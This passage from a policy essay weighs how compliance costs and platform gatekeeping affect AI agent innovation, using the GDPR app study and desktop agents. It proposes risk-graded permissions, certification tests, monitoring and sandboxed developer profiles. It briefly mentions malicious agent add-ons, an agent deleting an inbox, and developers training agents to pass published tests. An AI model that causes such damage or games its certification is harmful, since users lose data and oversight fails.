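*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) looks at the opposite change, a rise in developers' costs. It follows 4.1 million apps on Google Play from 2016 to 2019. When the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, took effect in May 2018, over a third of the available apps disappeared and the rate of new entries fell by 47.2 per cent.

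Their model explains why a moderate burden can eliminate good products. Before building an app, a developer estimates its revenue as

*r* = *ρ* + *ε*

where *ρ* is what the app would really earn and *ε* is the error in the estimate. The developer goes ahead only if *r* is greater than the cost of development, *C*. Suppose an agent would really earn $500,000 but its developer expects $120,000. With costs of $100,000, the developer builds it. If certification adds $50,000, the developer gives up, and a product worth half a million dollars never exists. If developers could predict success accurately, the extra cost would eliminate only products that were barely worth building.

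The data fit this account. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations within about a year fell nearly as much as the total number of new apps. Janßen and colleagues estimate that the lower rate of entry would eventually reduce the benefit consumers get from apps by 32 per cent. Apps also became less intrusive, though this partly continued an earlier trend.

It is much less certain that the GDPR caused the disappearances. A response from the University of Oxford (2022) points out that Google was removing old and low-quality apps from its store at about the same time. Google Play lost 116,654 apps in a single day in late March 2018, eight weeks before the law took effect. Apple's store, which serves Europeans under the same law, had no similar collapse. Janßen and colleagues had considered changes in Google's policies and judged that the timing did not fit, but the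 response argues that they missed the clear-out. If the response is right, Google removed many of the lost apps itself, which shows how quickly a platform owner can shrink its store, and many of those apps were probably clones or abandoned projects.

This criticism applies less to Janßen and colleagues' survey of 650 German developers, because it asked them directly about the law. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in 11 had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The survey covered one country and only developers still in business. It shows that compliance costs stopped some products, but it did not measure how good those products were.

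The GDPR is also an imperfect stand-in for controls on agents. It raised costs and reduced advertising income for a wide range of apps, but it did not stop apps from performing their main functions. A rule that bars an independent phone agent from operating other apps leaves its developer with almost nothing to sell, even if complying is cheap.

Scott Morton applies the same economics to openness and expects equal access to Android to raise the return on founding an AI company in Europe, which would attract founders and investors. This is a reasonable prediction rather than a measurement, and investors may care more about the cost of computing or the size of the American market.

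### What desktops can and cannot show

Desktops give some idea of what happens when agents need no store's approval. Most of the early agents that Bostoen and Krämer list, such as Anthropic's Computer Use and OpenAI's Operator, worked on desktops or in browsers. They imitated a person's clicks and typing, so they needed no interface built for agents. OpenClaw spread as software that people install on their own computers. Few of the open-source agents that Shao and colleagues studied ran on phones.

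This is good evidence that developers can build agents, and find users for them, without a platform owner choosing who may compete. It is weaker evidence that phone controls held phone agents back. Programmers work on desktops and tend to build tools for themselves first. Agents can also do more with a desktop's files, browsers and command lines than with a phone's closed apps.

Counting products can also be a misleading way to measure innovation. ClawHub, the store for OpenClaw's add-ons, nearly quadrupled in size within weeks in February 2026, but by Koi Security's count, about one add-on in 13 was malicious, so some of the growth came from malicious add-ons.

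The comparison is even weaker evidence about rates of harm. The malicious add-ons and the deleted inbox show that open agents can do serious damage, but we would need to know how many tasks each kind of agent carried out, and how many went wrong, to conclude that open agents are more dangerous than phone agents. The tasks also differ, so a coding agent is more likely to delete a database, while a phone agent is more likely to send a private message to the wrong person.

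The EU's order on Android could provide a fairer test. If Google opens screen automation to certified rivals in the EU in August 2027 but not elsewhere, researchers could compare similar phones inside and outside the EU, before and after the change. They could count the new assistants that gain regular users, and measure fraud reports and wrongful purchases per million tasks. Google could spoil the comparison by opening screen automation to rivals worldwide or by removing features from Gemini in the EU.

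### Rules that would reduce both kinds of cost

If access brings most of the innovation, as it did for handheld computers, there is a good case for grading access by risk outside Europe too. The main objection is that permissions can be more dangerous together than separately. The fake security app in Forsythe's example mainly needed to read notifications and send data over the internet, and many legitimate apps do both. So the owner should grade the whole set of permissions an agent holds and reassess it when the agent asks for another. Attackers will still find combinations that nobody thought to restrict, so a low-risk grade should not exempt an agent from monitoring.

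Published criteria, with a deadline for each decision and a right of appeal, would reduce delay and let developers find out what a product needs before they build it. Other developers learned little about how to comply from Apple's removal of the coding app Anything. If the exact test is published, however, developers can train agents to pass it and attackers can avoid whatever it covers. An examiner could publish the kinds of attack and the pass mark but keep the test cases secret and replace them regularly. An examiner rushing to meet a deadline may approve an unsafe agent, so a missed deadline should give the developer limited access, perhaps to actions the user can undo, and never full approval by default. Appeals need deadlines too, because a small company may run out of money while it waits.

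The platform owner's own agent should have to pass the same tests. Apple rejects this, arguing that it is responsible for the whole device, but if that responsibility makes Siri safer, Siri should pass easily. An owner whose own agent has to take the test also has less reason to make it arbitrary or slow. The same rules can still burden some developers more than others, as the $50,000 assessment does. The owner could charge by number of users, or pay for the tests itself as a cost of running the platform.

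Developers need somewhere to run experimental agents before anyone has certified them. Google's advanced flow offers a model for how users could get access, since its one-day wait protects people whom a scammer is rushing. But the flow only changes whether a user can install an app, and adds no restrictions on the app after installation. A developer mode for agents could add a separate profile with its own apps, files and accounts, where the agent could not read notifications or messages from the user's main profile. A hobbyist could test a shopping agent there with a prepaid card to cap its spending at $50.

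An agent without access to the user's real email and calendar is much less useful, so some people will sign in to their real accounts anyway. The profile cannot prevent this, but the agent gets only the accounts the user deliberately adds. A platform owner could also make the entry process so tedious that hardly anybody uses it. Scott Morton warns that platforms have thwarted users' choices before with burdensome permissions and warnings. To guard against this, the owner could publish how many people start the process, how many finish it, and how many of those later report fraud. If nine in ten gave up during the one-day wait, a survey could help determine whether they had escaped a scam or lost patience.
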